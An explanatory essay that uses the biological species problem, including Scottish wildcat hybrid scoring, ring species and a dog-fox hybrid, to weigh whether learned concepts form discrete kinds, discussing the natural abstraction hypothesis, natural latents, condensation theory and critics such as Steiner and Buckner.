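# Do learned concepts form discrete kinds or continua? The species problem as a test

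## What it means for concepts to be discrete, and what the species problem is

The species problem is the difficulty of saying what makes a group of organisms a species. Biologists agree about many particular species but have argued about the general definition since before Darwin. A similar question arises about concepts in general. Some researchers in artificial intelligence hold that very different minds, human and artificial, end up with the same concepts, and that these form a roughly discrete set, in which no concept has a near-identical alternative that would have worked as well. Others think that learned concepts shade into one another, so two minds could learn slightly different versions of an idea without either being wrong. Species are a good test case because biologists have gathered evidence for more than 150 years on whether species follow real divisions or divide up a continuum.

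### A cat with two labels

The Scottish wildcat (*Felis silvestris*) shows the difficulty in practice. Wildcats interbreed with domestic cats and produce fertile offspring. According to Saving Wildcats' *Identifying wildcats* (2025), an article from the project restoring the animal, telling the two apart by eye can be impossible. The distinction matters legally because killing a wildcat is an offence, while land managers may lawfully kill feral domestic cats. Yet UK law contains no definition of a wildcat, as the University of Exeter's *Managing domestic and wildcats is likely to remain fraught, new research warns* notes.

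Scotland's nature agency, NatureScot, filled this gap with a working rule in its *Definition of a Wildcat* (2023), which uses a coat score and a DNA test. For the coat score, an assessor rates seven markings, including the shape of the tail tip and the stripes on the nape. Each marking gets one point for the domestic form, two for an intermediate and three for the wildcat form, so totals run from 7 to 21. The DNA test uses 35 places in the genome to estimate the share of an animal's ancestry that comes from wildcats. This estimate, called the hybrid score, runs from 0 for a pure domestic cat to 1 for a pure wildcat. If the assessor has a good view of the coat but no DNA, the animal needs at least 17 points to count as a wildcat. If there is only DNA, the lower end of the hybrid score's margin of error must be at least 0.75.

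Coat scores and DNA tests can classify the same cat differently. Senn, Ghazali and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing the victim from the threat*, tested 19 cats that surveyors had trapped in 2013 and 2014 in areas where they expected to find wildcats. All 19 were hybrids by DNA, but their coat scores ran as high as 20, so at least one would have passed as a wildcat on its coat alone. When both scores are available, NatureScot weighs them together, so a cat with a doubtful DNA result needs a higher coat score. For some borderline candidates for captive breeding, there is no fixed rule, and a committee of specialists decides.

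Even a perfect ancestry test would only give a cat a score, say 0.71, and somebody would still have to decide whether that score makes it a wildcat. Senn and colleagues explain that conservationists chose the 0.75 line by looking at the scores of the cats they had and weighing two risks. A stricter line would leave too few animals to breed without inbreeding, while a looser one would let in more domestic ancestry. This leaves open whether another group of people would have drawn the line there, and whether a machine that had examined every cat in Scotland would have drawn a line at all.

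### Concepts, abstractions and representations

An abstraction is a summary that throws detail away. Erik, Leon and Lawrence's long review of the subject, *Natural Abstractions*, uses a computer chip as an example. Nobody could track every electron in the chip, but an engineer can predict what it will do nearly as well as if they had, by tracking only the voltages at certain points. The engineer can then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logical circuit. In symbols, an abstraction is a function *f* that takes the full state *x* of a system and returns a much smaller summary *f*(*x*) that still predicts the things that matter. The everyday concept "cat" similarly leaves out the position of each hair but keeps enough for a person to expect purring, hunting and kittens.

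Many possible categories are useless for learning about their members. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts "dog" with "round and green things", a class that includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Its members share only being round and green, so we learn nothing more about an object by learning that it belongs to the class. Khalidi also distinguishes kinds, which are groupings in the world, from the concepts that represent them. This distinction matters here because a kind with blurred boundaries could be represented by a concept with sharp ones, or the reverse.

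In an AI system, the counterpart of a concept is an internal representation. A neural network converts its input, such as a photograph, into long lists of numbers, which a series of layers transforms into an output. The network has a representation of "cat" if some pattern in the numbers reliably appears when the photograph shows a cat, and if later layers use that pattern. The pattern forms during training. Researchers look for it by training a simple classifier to predict from the numbers whether the photograph shows a cat. They can then test whether the network uses the pattern by altering it and seeing whether the output changes. Since the numbers vary by degrees, a representation may be graded even when the network's output is a single word.

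The researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that certain summaries, called natural abstractions, help to predict so many other things that most minds, human and artificial, learn from the same stock of them. Erik and colleagues give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has no use for the movement of each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps those tiny effects before they reach it. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and they would matter just as much to a creature with quite different goals. The hypothesis also makes the claim at issue here, that the abstractions minds really use form a roughly discrete set. The set is only roughly discrete because minds with different values or surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of a concept, but the hypothesis holds that these differences are too small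 for neighbouring concepts to blend into each other. *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the whole hypothesis, arguing that when systems do converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike.

### The species problem

The question "what is a species?" combines two questions. *Mystery of Mysteries* (2019), a paper on Darwin's view of species, distinguishes particular species, such as *Homo sapiens* or the domestic dog, from the species category, the general class that is supposed to include them all and exclude varieties below and genera above. A biologist can be sure of particular species and still doubt the category, and on this reading Darwin did. He thought that living things were not grouped arbitrarily, as stars are in constellations, yet he found no principled difference between a species and a well-marked variety. In a letter of December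 1856 to the botanist Joseph Hooker, he made fun of his colleagues' conflicting standards. Some went by resemblance, some by an original act of creation, and some treated sterility as an unfailing test that others thought worthless. He believed these conflicts came from trying "to define the indefinable".

For decades afterwards, "the species problem" meant the problem of how species arise. *Species, Concepts of* (Mallet, Seixas and Thawornwattana, 2022) describes how it came to mean the problem of what species are, as biologists adopted a definition based on interbreeding from the 1930s onwards. A species concept is a rule for what makes a set of organisms one species, and this definition is the best-known one. The zoologist Ernst Mayr gave it its standard form, the biological species concept, which defines a species as a group of natural populations that interbreed with one another and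 are reproductively isolated from other such groups.

Gene flow is the movement of genes between populations, usually because animals migrate and mate or because pollen travels. Reproductive isolation is anything that stops two populations from producing fertile offspring together. It may act before fertilisation, as when animals refuse each other as mates, or afterwards, as when the young die or grow up sterile. Barker (2022), in *We Are Nearly Ready to Begin the Species Problem*, splits Mayr's rule into two conditions: genes flow between the populations inside the group, and they do not flow between the group and outsiders.

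Many groups that biologists treat as species fail one condition or both. Asexual organisms fail because they don't interbreed, and Theodosius Dobzhansky, who championed the interbreeding definition before Mayr, concluded that they could not have species at all. Rival concepts define species by ancestry, ecological role or visible differences, but none has won general acceptance. Barker contrasts species with chemical elements. Between about 1910 and the 1930s, chemists worked out and accepted the theory that an element is a type of atom whose instances all have the same number of protons. Nobody has found a comparable property that defines species.

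Mallet and colleagues say they side with Darwin, but they still think any naturalist can see that species in one locality are usually fairly objective. In their view, the confusion starts when biologists try to extend these clear local distinctions across continents and geological time.

Local distinctions between species are most likely to fail with hybrids. A hybrid is the offspring of parents from two distinguishable populations, or a descendant of such offspring. A kitten with one wildcat parent and one domestic parent has a hybrid score of 0.5. If it grows up and mates with a wildcat, their young average 0.75, and if those young also mate with wildcats, the next generation averages 0.875. The Scottish threshold is therefore equivalent to about one domestic grandparent. Once hybrids also mate with each other, any score becomes possible, so hybrids can fill the space between the two groups.

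### Four senses of "discrete"

People who disagree about whether categories are discrete are often talking about different properties. Four of them matter for species and for concepts generally.

A domain has **gaps** when the things in it fall into groups with few or no intermediates. The weights of coins in a pocket have gaps because they bunch at a handful of values, whereas the heights of adults do not. Gaps can also close, as they have among Scottish cats. Of 60 museum specimens dating from the 1890s to the 1980s, 54 pass the DNA test for a wildcat, though gamekeepers probably favoured cats that looked like wildcats. Kitchener and Senn (2023), in *Scottish Wildcat Action (SWA) Specialist Report*, count only 23 that pass among 378 wild-living cats sampled since 1989, and the scores now form a continuum. Hybrid zones, the areas where two distinguishable populations meet and produce mixed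 offspring, are the natural place to study whether gaps persist after contact.

**Sharp membership**, by contrast, means that each thing is either in the category or out of it. Legal adulthood has sharp membership even though human ages have no gap. In a country that sets it at 18, a person is outside the category one day and inside it the next. There can also be a gap without sharp membership. Dogs and pampas foxes are widely separated, having diverged some 6.7 million years ago, but a hybrid of the two doesn't fit clearly into either category. The first such hybrid on record was hit by a car in 2021 near Vacaria in southern Brazil. Staff at a university veterinary hospital moved her from the wildlife ward to the kennel and back again because she barked like a dog but refused dog food and ate small rodents, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Pesquisadores identificam animal híbrido misterioso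 no Brasil* (2023). Szynwelski, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Hybridization in Canids*, counted 76 chromosomes in her cells. This is the number expected in a cross, which would inherit half of a dog's 78 and half of a pampas fox's 74. Other genetic markers also indicated that she was a hybrid of the two.

Ring species also challenge the idea that species membership is sharp. A ring species is a chain of populations around a barrier, such as a mountain range, in which neighbouring populations interbreed but the two end populations do not interbreed where they meet. The ends look like two species, but there is no obvious place along the chain to divide them.

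**Separation of concepts** is a property of concepts rather than of the things they sort. It holds when no other equally natural concept lies arbitrarily close to a given one. "Tall" fails because a cutoff at 180 centimetres and a cutoff at 181 have equal claims. "Bicycle" does much better, since it is hard to think of a category that differs from it only slightly and would be just as useful. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs this property, and Erik and colleagues give a cleaner example of what it rules out. A spinning gear has a speed of rotation, ω, and a temperature, *T*. A mind could in principle track the blend *a*ω + *bT* instead of either quantity, and small changes to *a* and *b* would give endless almost identical blends. The hypothesis predicts that minds will track speed and temperature rather than the blends. In biology, the rival species concepts provide the test. If two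 of them sort organisms almost identically and are equally useful, then "species" has a close neighbour.

Categories have **non-overlap** when any two are either disjoint or nested, as streets lie within towns and towns within countries. The supermarket categories "frozen" and "vegetarian" lack it, since each contains only part of the other, though both are clear and have no close rivals. Rival species concepts can also produce overlapping groups. If one concept groups populations A and B without C, and another groups B and C without A, the two groups share B but neither contains the other, even if each has sharp edges.

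Concepts can be well separated even when their edges are blurred, and this combination causes the most confusion. Suppose 1,000 animals have known hybrid scores, with 480 below 0.1, 480 above 0.9, and 40 scattered in between. Those 40 have no clear membership, but anyone sorting the animals would still find two groups, not five, and would not split them at 0.05. If a regulator then demanded a sharp line at 0.75, lines at 0.74 and 0.76 would work equally well, so requiring sharp membership creates many near-identical rival concepts. A concept that describes each group by where its members cluster does not have to choose among them. A hybrid zone full of animals that nobody can classify would therefore be evidence against sharp membership, and against gaps if there were enough of them, but it would leave open whether a second learner would have found different groups.

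## The view that natural concepts form a discrete set

John Wentworth expects a second learner to find the same groups as the first. In his account, no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another, so pointing near one is enough to pick it out.

His example is snow. People who have always lived on an island near the equator may have no concept of it. The hypothesis permits this, because different minds can use different parts of the same stock of abstractions. It rules out two people having intuitive notions of snow that are almost but not exactly the same. Their written definitions may differ slightly, but Wentworth doesn't think that people store word meanings as definitions. Someone who lives with snow may distinguish many kinds of it, and Wentworth expects those finer concepts to be discrete too.

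People can also pick out an abstraction long before they know much about it. When people discovered with microscopes that wood consists of cells, they learned a new fact about the same things they had been calling trees.

Erik and colleagues point out that every small patch of the spinning gear carries information about both the gear's speed, ω, and its temperature, *T*, so an observer could work out either of them, or any blend *a*ω + *bT*, from any patch. Anyone who counts speed and temperature as natural but not the blends therefore needs some other reason to exclude the blends, because speed and temperature are no easier to find in many places than the blends are.

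Erik and colleagues add the caveat that the set is only roughly discrete, which strictly means dropping the words "arbitrarily close" from the claim. The claim then requires that people's versions of "snow" differ from one another far less than any of them differs from "frost" or "sleet". Charlie Steiner, a critic of the hypothesis, suspects that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for even this weaker claim to hold.

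### Learning a word from a few examples

The most familiar evidence for the view is how quickly people learn words. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay explaining Wentworth's theory informally, makes the argument with a photograph. A one-megabyte image file holds 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule for the word "dog" must answer yes or no for each image, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules. Even an image of four black-or-white pixels has 16 possible forms and therefore allows 2^16 = 65,536 rules.

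Each labelled example supplies at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve the number of remaining rules. A learner who began with every rule open would therefore need about 2^8,000,000 examples, one for each possible image. Yet people usually understand what someone means by "dog" after one to five examples. Learners must therefore rule out nearly all the alternatives before anyone says the word. They have already noticed patterns by looking at the world, and the examples only select one from a short list. Allowing for doubtful cases would change the numbers but not this conclusion.

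The essay then adds that people agree about dogs without having seen the same dogs. If so, a person must be able to find the patterns on the list in any typical sample.

The argument from fast learning rules out the idea that people could attach words to any set of images. It gives weaker support to the claim that concepts are separate, because a few examples can also pick out a point on a continuum. Suppose a learner knows that a word applies to all cats above some cutoff on a hybrid score from 0 to 1, and only has to find the cutoff. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, and each has others arbitrarily close to it. But if a teacher labels a cat at 0.5, then one at the midpoint of the remaining range, and so on, five labels narrow the cutoff to a range 1/32 wide. Teacher and learner would then agree about nearly every cat while holding slightly different concepts. Fast learning therefore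 requires a short list of possible concepts only if we count nearly identical concepts as one.

The argument also does not settle where the list comes from. Two children have similar eyes and brains, and if those brains favour the same patterns, the children will agree about dogs even if the world contains many equally good alternatives. Critics who attribute convergence to similarity between learners would give this explanation.

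In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, put the hypothesis in terms that fit either explanation. In statistical learning theory, a learner that can choose only from a small set of rules tends to do well on new cases after few examples, and natural abstractions could be that small set. Filan also mentioned that neural networks can memorise images of random pixels with random labels, but take longer to do so than with real photographs. This suggests that a preference for some patterns over others is not unique to human brains. However, it is evidence about which rules are easy to learn, and such a preference could favour a whole smooth family of rules.

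In the same interview, Wentworth accepted that good performance alone does not force a system to use natural abstractions. A system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt them before producing its output, behaving perfectly even though its internal activity looked like noise. He expects the extra pressure towards natural abstractions to come from robustness, because training and evolution favour strategies that still work when the data or the system's internal settings change a little. To show that the resulting concepts are discrete, researchers would need finer comparisons, such as whether people who agree about ordinary dogs also agree about borderline cases.

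### Clusters and circular definitions

Some dogs have three legs, and some cars have lost their wheels. According to the essay, a word can cover such exceptions because it refers to a cluster of things with similar properties. A precise definition of "dog" would give the cluster's statistics, such as the usual number of legs and how often it varies. One three-legged dog barely changes those statistics, so exceptions would undermine the separation between concepts only if they became so common that a different set of clusters described the animals equally well.

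Clusters can change when the world changes. The essay imagines manufacturers building new vehicles that fall between minivans and pickup trucks, until the old clusters no longer fit. Interbreeding has had a similar effect on Scottish cats. But an observer who groups the same vehicles differently does not change which clusters exist.

This account appears circular, because we need to know which animals are dogs to learn the general properties of dogs, but we need those properties to tell which animals are dogs. Standard clustering programs deal with this by alternating between finding the clusters' members and finding their general properties. They start with an estimated centre for each cluster, assign every item to the nearest centre, and recalculate the centres from those assignments. They repeat these last two steps until nothing changes.

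Six cats might have hybrid scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. A poor first guess would put the two cluster centres at 0.02 and 0.05. Only the first cat is nearer to 0.02, so the other five form the second cluster, whose centre moves to their average of 0.59. The second and third cats are now nearer to the first centre, so they switch clusters. The centres become 0.05 and 0.94, and no cat switches again. Starting from 0.94 and 0.98 gives the same result. With more complicated data, different starting points can lead to different stable answers, but according to the essay there are usually only a few, and most clusters turn up in most runs. The essay compares choosing a concept to taking a book from a shelf that the environment has stocked.

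Whether clustering gives a discrete set of stable answers depends on the data. If points are spread evenly over a disc and divided into two clusters, a cut along any diameter is stable, since every point is already on the same side as its nearest cluster centre. The diameter can be at any angle, so the stable answers form a continuum. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 do have a single stable division into two, at 0.5, but there is no gap in the scores there, and a division into three would be just as good. The clustering argument explains how separate concepts could arise if the data are clumped, but it cannot establish that they are.

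A different objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that we know to compare genomes, fur and barking only because we already know what dogs are like. The argument is therefore still circular, but in its choice of properties rather than its choice of animals.

Wentworth replied by treating the two halves of a circular definition as equations, *x* = *f*(*y*) and *y* = *g*(*x*). If the second restates the first, as with *x* = 2*y* and *y* = *x*/2, they have infinitely many solutions and so define nothing. If they are different, as with *x* = 2*y* and *y* = *x* − 3, they can determine a solution, here *x* = 6 and *y* = 3. Cluster assignments and cluster centres depend on each other in this second way. There may be several solutions, but each typically has no others immediately around it.

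As Wentworth acknowledged, this answers the charge of circularity but not the complaint about the choice of properties. For that, he relies on robustness. If an observer gets roughly the same cluster from genomes, faces or barks, it matters little which properties they started with. How far this holds depends on the animals. The choice matters a good deal for Scottish cats, whose coats and DNA can put them in different clusters.

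### Natural latents

Wentworth's more recent work replaces the picture of clusters with a probabilistic definition. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. Let *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be parts of a system, and let Λ be a latent. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

The first is **mediation**, which means that the parts are statistically independent once we know Λ. For two parts, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ), and similarly for more. Real systems meet this condition only approximately, so the definition allows an error of up to *m* bits. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true probabilities are from those of a model in which the parts are exactly independent given Λ.

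The second is **redundancy**, which means that we can work out Λ from any one part alone. For every part *X*ⱼ, the entropy H(Λ | *X*ⱼ) is at most the error *r*. This entropy is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after examining that part. If *r* is zero, each part completely determines Λ.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any sizeable region, which is redundancy. The molecules in two distant regions move chaotically, so once we know the temperature, learning the details of one region gives us almost no further information about the other, which is mediation. Neighbouring regions push on each other directly, so the mediation error *m* is small only for regions some distance apart. We can determine the temperature from one region only to a certain precision, so the redundancy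 error *r* is small only if we round the temperature to that precision.

Many systems have no natural latent. Three flips of a bent coin are independent once we know how bent it is, but we can't work that out from a single flip. Similarly, one dog is an unreliable guide to dogs in general, since it may have three legs. The essay therefore uses large random groups of dogs as its parts, perhaps 1,000 in each, because any such group would reveal the general properties of dogs fairly well. There can also be a natural latent within a single animal. Whether it is a dog can be a natural latent over its face, fur and genome, because we can tell from any one of them, and knowing it makes the three much less correlated.

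### Why two natural latents must agree

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two models could make identical predictions with quite different internal parts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when this cannot happen. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Their main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable.

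The exact version has a short justification. Suppose that Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that anyone can calculate another variable, Λ′, from either part alone. Given the value of Λ, the two parts are independent, so the Λ′ that Alice calculates from *X*₁ must be independent of the Λ′ that Bob calculates from *X*₂. But their answers always match, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it never varies. So Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ, and anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

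With approximate conditions, a little uncertainty remains:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *m* + 2*r*

Here *m* is the mediation error of Λ and *r* is the redundancy error of Λ′. If *m* is 0.01 bits and *r* is 0.02 bits, a person who knows Λ has at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty left about Λ′. The proven limit gets looser as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large batches.

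A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. If Alice and Bob each have one, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other. The two latents carry the same information, though Alice and Bob may express it differently, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can be sure of translating only if her latent is natural. Bob may use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, because once he knows one part, nothing about it is left to depend on the other. To be sure of recovering her latent from whatever Bob chooses, Alice must be able to recover it from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

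### The gap between agreement and discreteness

For one system divided into parts in one way, an exact natural latent has no slightly different alternative, because any alternative would carry the same information. Approximate latents can differ slightly, within limits that depend on the size of the errors, which is consistent with the claim that the set of natural concepts is roughly discrete.

But the theorem applies to continuous quantities as well as categories. Temperature is a natural latent, and the theorem gives no reason to divide it into "hot" and "cold". Similarly, a cat's hybrid score might be a natural abstraction even if "wildcat" is not.

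The theorem also does not exclude blends of speed and temperature. Speed alone is not a natural latent over the patches of a gear, because the patches still have a temperature in common after we know the speed. The natural latent is the pair (ω, *T*). But the pair (*a*ω + *bT*, *a*ω − *bT*) carries the same information, since we can recover the speed and the temperature from it. The theorem treats the two pairs as equivalent, so it cannot explain why a mind would think in terms of speed and temperature rather than in blends of them.

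In their 2023 review, Erik and colleagues found no existing result showing that natural concepts form a discrete set. The mathematics defined all of a system's redundant information at once, with no way to divide it into separate abstractions. They also found no theorem showing that evolution or training would lead minds to learn this information. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism. The 2025 theorem strengthens the case that latents agree, but it still treats the shared information as a single block.

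A related difficulty is that similar systems have similar natural latents. The general properties of dogs in Britain differ slightly from those of dogs in Britain and Ireland, and one could change the population one dog at a time. The theorem compares latents over the same parts, so it does not imply a gap between the latents of such similar populations.

Carrying the same information is also a weak kind of agreement. Erik and colleagues give the example of a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but someone with only the output cannot use it. Two minds could therefore carry the same information without either being able to understand the other.

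All these results also depend on how we divide the system into parts. Erik and colleagues consider two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the parts are the two positions, we can tell which side the particles are on from either one, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could equally describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance carries no information about the side, so that information is no longer redundant.

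Wentworth replies that the physical world provides a natural way to divide it into parts. Things directly affect only what is near them, so it makes sense to treat each region of space as a part, and an animal's senses don't normally combine signals from five distant places. How we describe the inside of each region doesn't affect the result. One reviewer doubted that this settles the question, because physicists regularly describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which is not a local description. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts. Biologists often don't have such an agreement, since the parts could be individual cats, places in one cat's genome, or whole populations.

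### Condensation

One way to distinguish physical quantities such as speed and temperature is by which things share them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes two gas-filled pistons that push against each other until they settle at the same pressure, though their temperatures may differ. Two pistons in thermal contact, by contrast, come to the same temperature. Similarly, a gear has the same speed as an identical gear that it drives, and the same temperature as the oil around it.

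Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, uses this kind of pattern systematically. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks a set of questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to carry as little text as possible. If two notebooks contain the same material, the clerk sometimes carries it twice, so it is better to put it in a shared notebook. If one notebook contains unrelated material, the clerk carries pages that nobody asked for. Ordinary data compression minimizes only total length and can produce an unreadable mass, whereas condensation, in Demski's phrase, "forms discrete droplets".

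*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing the words separately takes 2 bits each, so a question about two words uses 4 bits. But the two words together contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic. If we store the topic once, with a tag for each of the three words, the same question uses 3 bits.

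The blends also do worse under the same accounting. Suppose one notebook holds the speed, with tags for the two gears, and another holds the temperature, with tags for the first gear and the oil. A clerk answering a question about the second gear needs only the speed notebook. If the notebooks held two blends of speed and temperature instead, the clerk would need both. The theory therefore gives a reason to choose speed and temperature over the blends, which the theorem about natural latents does not.

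Condensation is perfect when answering any set of questions requires reading exactly as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this correspondence, and that condensation extends it to smaller pieces of information. The correspondence holds between each piece taken together with all the more widely shared pieces above it, which is looser than a match between individual pieces. Condensation also merges any latents that bear on the same observations, so if we study a gear on its own, speed and temperature still form a single block.

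Demski warns that some data do not allow even an approximately perfect condensation, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. Kirchner tried the scoring method on small language models and found that it gave a sensible ranking of several ways to extract concepts, but did not test whether two good condensations agree. The tags also depend on what counts as an observation, such as a word or a whole clause, so the problem of choosing the parts remains.

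*Research directions in condensation* (2026) sketches, without proofs, when the concepts of two learners with nearly perfect condensations should match one to one. If both learners' concepts are well separated, meaning roughly that any two concepts bear on sufficiently different sets of observations, each concept should have a single counterpart. If only one learner's concepts are well separated, one of them may match several of the other learner's concepts together. If neither learner's are, each concept still follows from a small group of the other learner's concepts but may have no single counterpart. These results replace a general claim about discreteness with a condition that only some data will meet.

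A random walk does not meet this condition. Suppose a walker tosses a coin 1,000 times and moves one pace left or right after each toss. One learner summarises the walk by recording the walker's position at step 500, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Given the position at step 500, the earlier and later parts of the walk are independent, so mediation holds exactly. It also holds exactly for a second learner who first divides the walk at step 480. The positions at steps 480 and 500 typically differ by only about four paces, and each learner could estimate any of the other's records from a few of their own. Yet their records do not match one to one, and nothing about the walk makes step 500 a better place to divide it than step 480.

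## The view that learned concepts shade into one another

Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis think that many everyday concepts have no single best boundary, just as nothing about a random walk favours dividing it at step 500 over step 480. They accept that the structure of the world rules out most ways of grouping things, but think it leaves families of slightly different concepts that would serve a learner about equally well.

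### Too many natural abstractions

In *Take 4* (2022), Charlie Steiner objects to a plan for making AI safe. The plan assumes that "human values" is a natural abstraction, so an AI that learned to predict people would have nearly the same concept of human values as people do. Its designers would then only have to find that concept and make it the AI's goal. The obvious worry is that human values might not be a natural abstraction, but Steiner argues that the plan also runs into trouble if there are too many natural abstractions.

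People talk about each other in several ways, and "human values" can refer to more than one concept. An economist might mean what people choose when they spend their own money, while a priest might mean what they believe to be right. If none of these concepts is natural, the plan fails. But if one is natural, Steiner finds it just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they might even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then rule out most of the wrong concepts, but the plan needs it to rule out almost all of them. Designers would have to rule out the rest by choosing their examples more carefully and setting higher standards for telling good results from bad.

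Natural latents can multiply in a similar way. A commenter pointed out to Wentworth and Lorell that any group of dogs has its own shared properties, including the group of grey dogs with three legs. Twenty dogs can form more than a million groups, so no learner could track a latent for each. Wentworth answers this kind of worry by saying that a latent spread over more of the world is more likely to matter to any particular mind. That favours "dog" over "grey three-legged dog", but it helps less in choosing between several concepts of human values that all apply to everybody.

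In a follow-up, *Take 5*, Steiner distinguishes abstractions that most minds would find useful from vital ones, without which a mind could not do certain tasks. Training pushes a neural network strongly towards vital abstractions. Steiner suspects that "discrete object" may be vital but that "human values" is not. When several concepts would work, a network tends to settle on the first one it finds, because finding another would not improve its score. Which one it finds first can depend on its random starting settings, so two networks could learn different concepts from the same data.

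One reply to Steiner proposed a standard between "useful" and "vital": an abstraction is natural if systems shaped by local selection (gradual improvement by small changes) reliably arrive at it. This would exclude useful concepts that are hard to reach, but would give no basis for choosing between two neighbouring concepts that are equally easy to reach.

### Degrees of naturalness

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some natural abstractions are more natural than others. A concept ranks higher if efficient learning methods favour it more strongly and it has a simpler place in efficient models of the world. AI systems should then use the highest-ranking version of a concept, however many other versions exist.

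But a ranking can have a clear winner even when its neighbours score almost as high. Suppose the concepts in a family differ only in a cutoff *c*, and the naturalness of each is 1 − (*c* − 0.75)². A cutoff of 0.75 scores highest, but 0.74 scores 0.9999, and a learner with limited data could easily settle on 0.74 instead. The concept with the highest average score across learners may also be one that none of them would choose. If half of them favour cutoffs near 0.6 and the other half favour cutoffs near 0.8, the average can peak at 0.7.

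The ranking would restore separation only if naturalness fell abruptly on either side of the top-ranked abstraction. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, one reader took this to be the strong form of Wentworth's hypothesis, in which the effort abstractions require is "very punctuated" rather than smoothly varying. Wentworth preferred to say that a mind can reason correctly without abstractions, though with enormous effort, or reason with little effort using wrong ones. To reason correctly with little effort, it has to use natural abstractions.

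This works well for the gears, because a clerk who must give exact answers has to carry more information once any temperature is mixed into the speed notebook. It works less well for cutoffs, because a rule that uses 0.74 needs no more information than one that uses 0.75 and can be just as accurate.

*Contra Steiner* also defines "ideal values" as the human values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. It guesses that the most natural concept nearby is a minimal model of what different versions of these values have in common. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, because the AI would learn something other than the values we wanted. The reply asserted, without argument, that the minimal model would still be a safe goal. But the common core of several notions of fairness, for example, might forbid theft and leave inheritance open, so an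 AI with only that core would need some other way to decide about inheritance.

### Concepts that change by small steps

The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a more general argument about blurred categories in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind*. He asks whether psychologists' categories of mental representation are natural kinds, not whether "chimpanzee" is one. He argues against the idea that a kind is scientifically important because all and only its members are similar in some distinctive way.

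Transitional gradation occurs when a systematic process, such as evolution or learning, produces a series of intermediate forms connecting two supposed kinds. Buckner takes species as his model. He would tolerate even many hard cases if the rest were clear. But where intermediates abound, he argues, any standard of similarity we use to separate the kinds is arbitrary, since people who knew all the facts could still dispute it. In his words, we "feel for a joint and find only smooth continua". Biologists can't ignore the variation, because natural selection acts on it and so it helps explain how species arise.

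Buckner finds the same pattern in how people represent categories. A prototype summarizes a category's typical features, whereas an ideal model is built around the features that best serve some purpose. The ideal food for a diet has zero calories, although few foods do. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found in 1985 that typical and ideal features both influenced people's judgements in every type of category he examined, though to different degrees. If prototypes and ideals were separate kinds of representation, we might instead expect people to use prototypes for some categories and ideals for others.

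Experience shifts the balance towards ideals. According to the most popular explanation, people who repeatedly have to tell two categories apart make fewer mistakes if they exaggerate the differences, so their concepts gradually become caricatures. The direction of the change depends on what they practise. For example, researchers found that American bird experts and Itza' Maya foragers had developed different ideals.

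Doctors seem to be a counterexample, because novices, intermediates and experts diagnose patients in three distinct ways. Novices rely on a few surface signs, intermediates reason from anatomy and causes, and experts use specialised clinical concepts. Buckner replies that experts can break their concepts down into chains of simpler inferences when asked to explain a diagnosis. He concludes that practice has gradually compressed the earlier reasoning into the expert concepts.

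Gradual learning does not show that the concepts along the way are equally good. A child might move by small steps from thinking of whales as fish to thinking of them as mammals, and every halfway version might lead to worse predictions than the final one. The bird study is better evidence for close rivals because experienced people ended up with different concepts. But it compared only a few groups, so it cannot show whether the possible end points form a continuum.

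Buckner also accepts that categories can be more or less graded and that graded categories can be useful. His argument therefore applies only weakly to a population of 1,000 animals in which only 40 fall between two dense groups. It applies more strongly to cases such as depression, where he cites large studies that found no break between ordinary unhappiness and depressive disorders.

### Senses, limits and goals

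*Abstractions are not Natural* attributes variation in concepts to differences between learners. Suppose two otherwise identical systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. Physical limits matter too, since a tarantula could not learn our concept of Bulgaria however much history it was taught.

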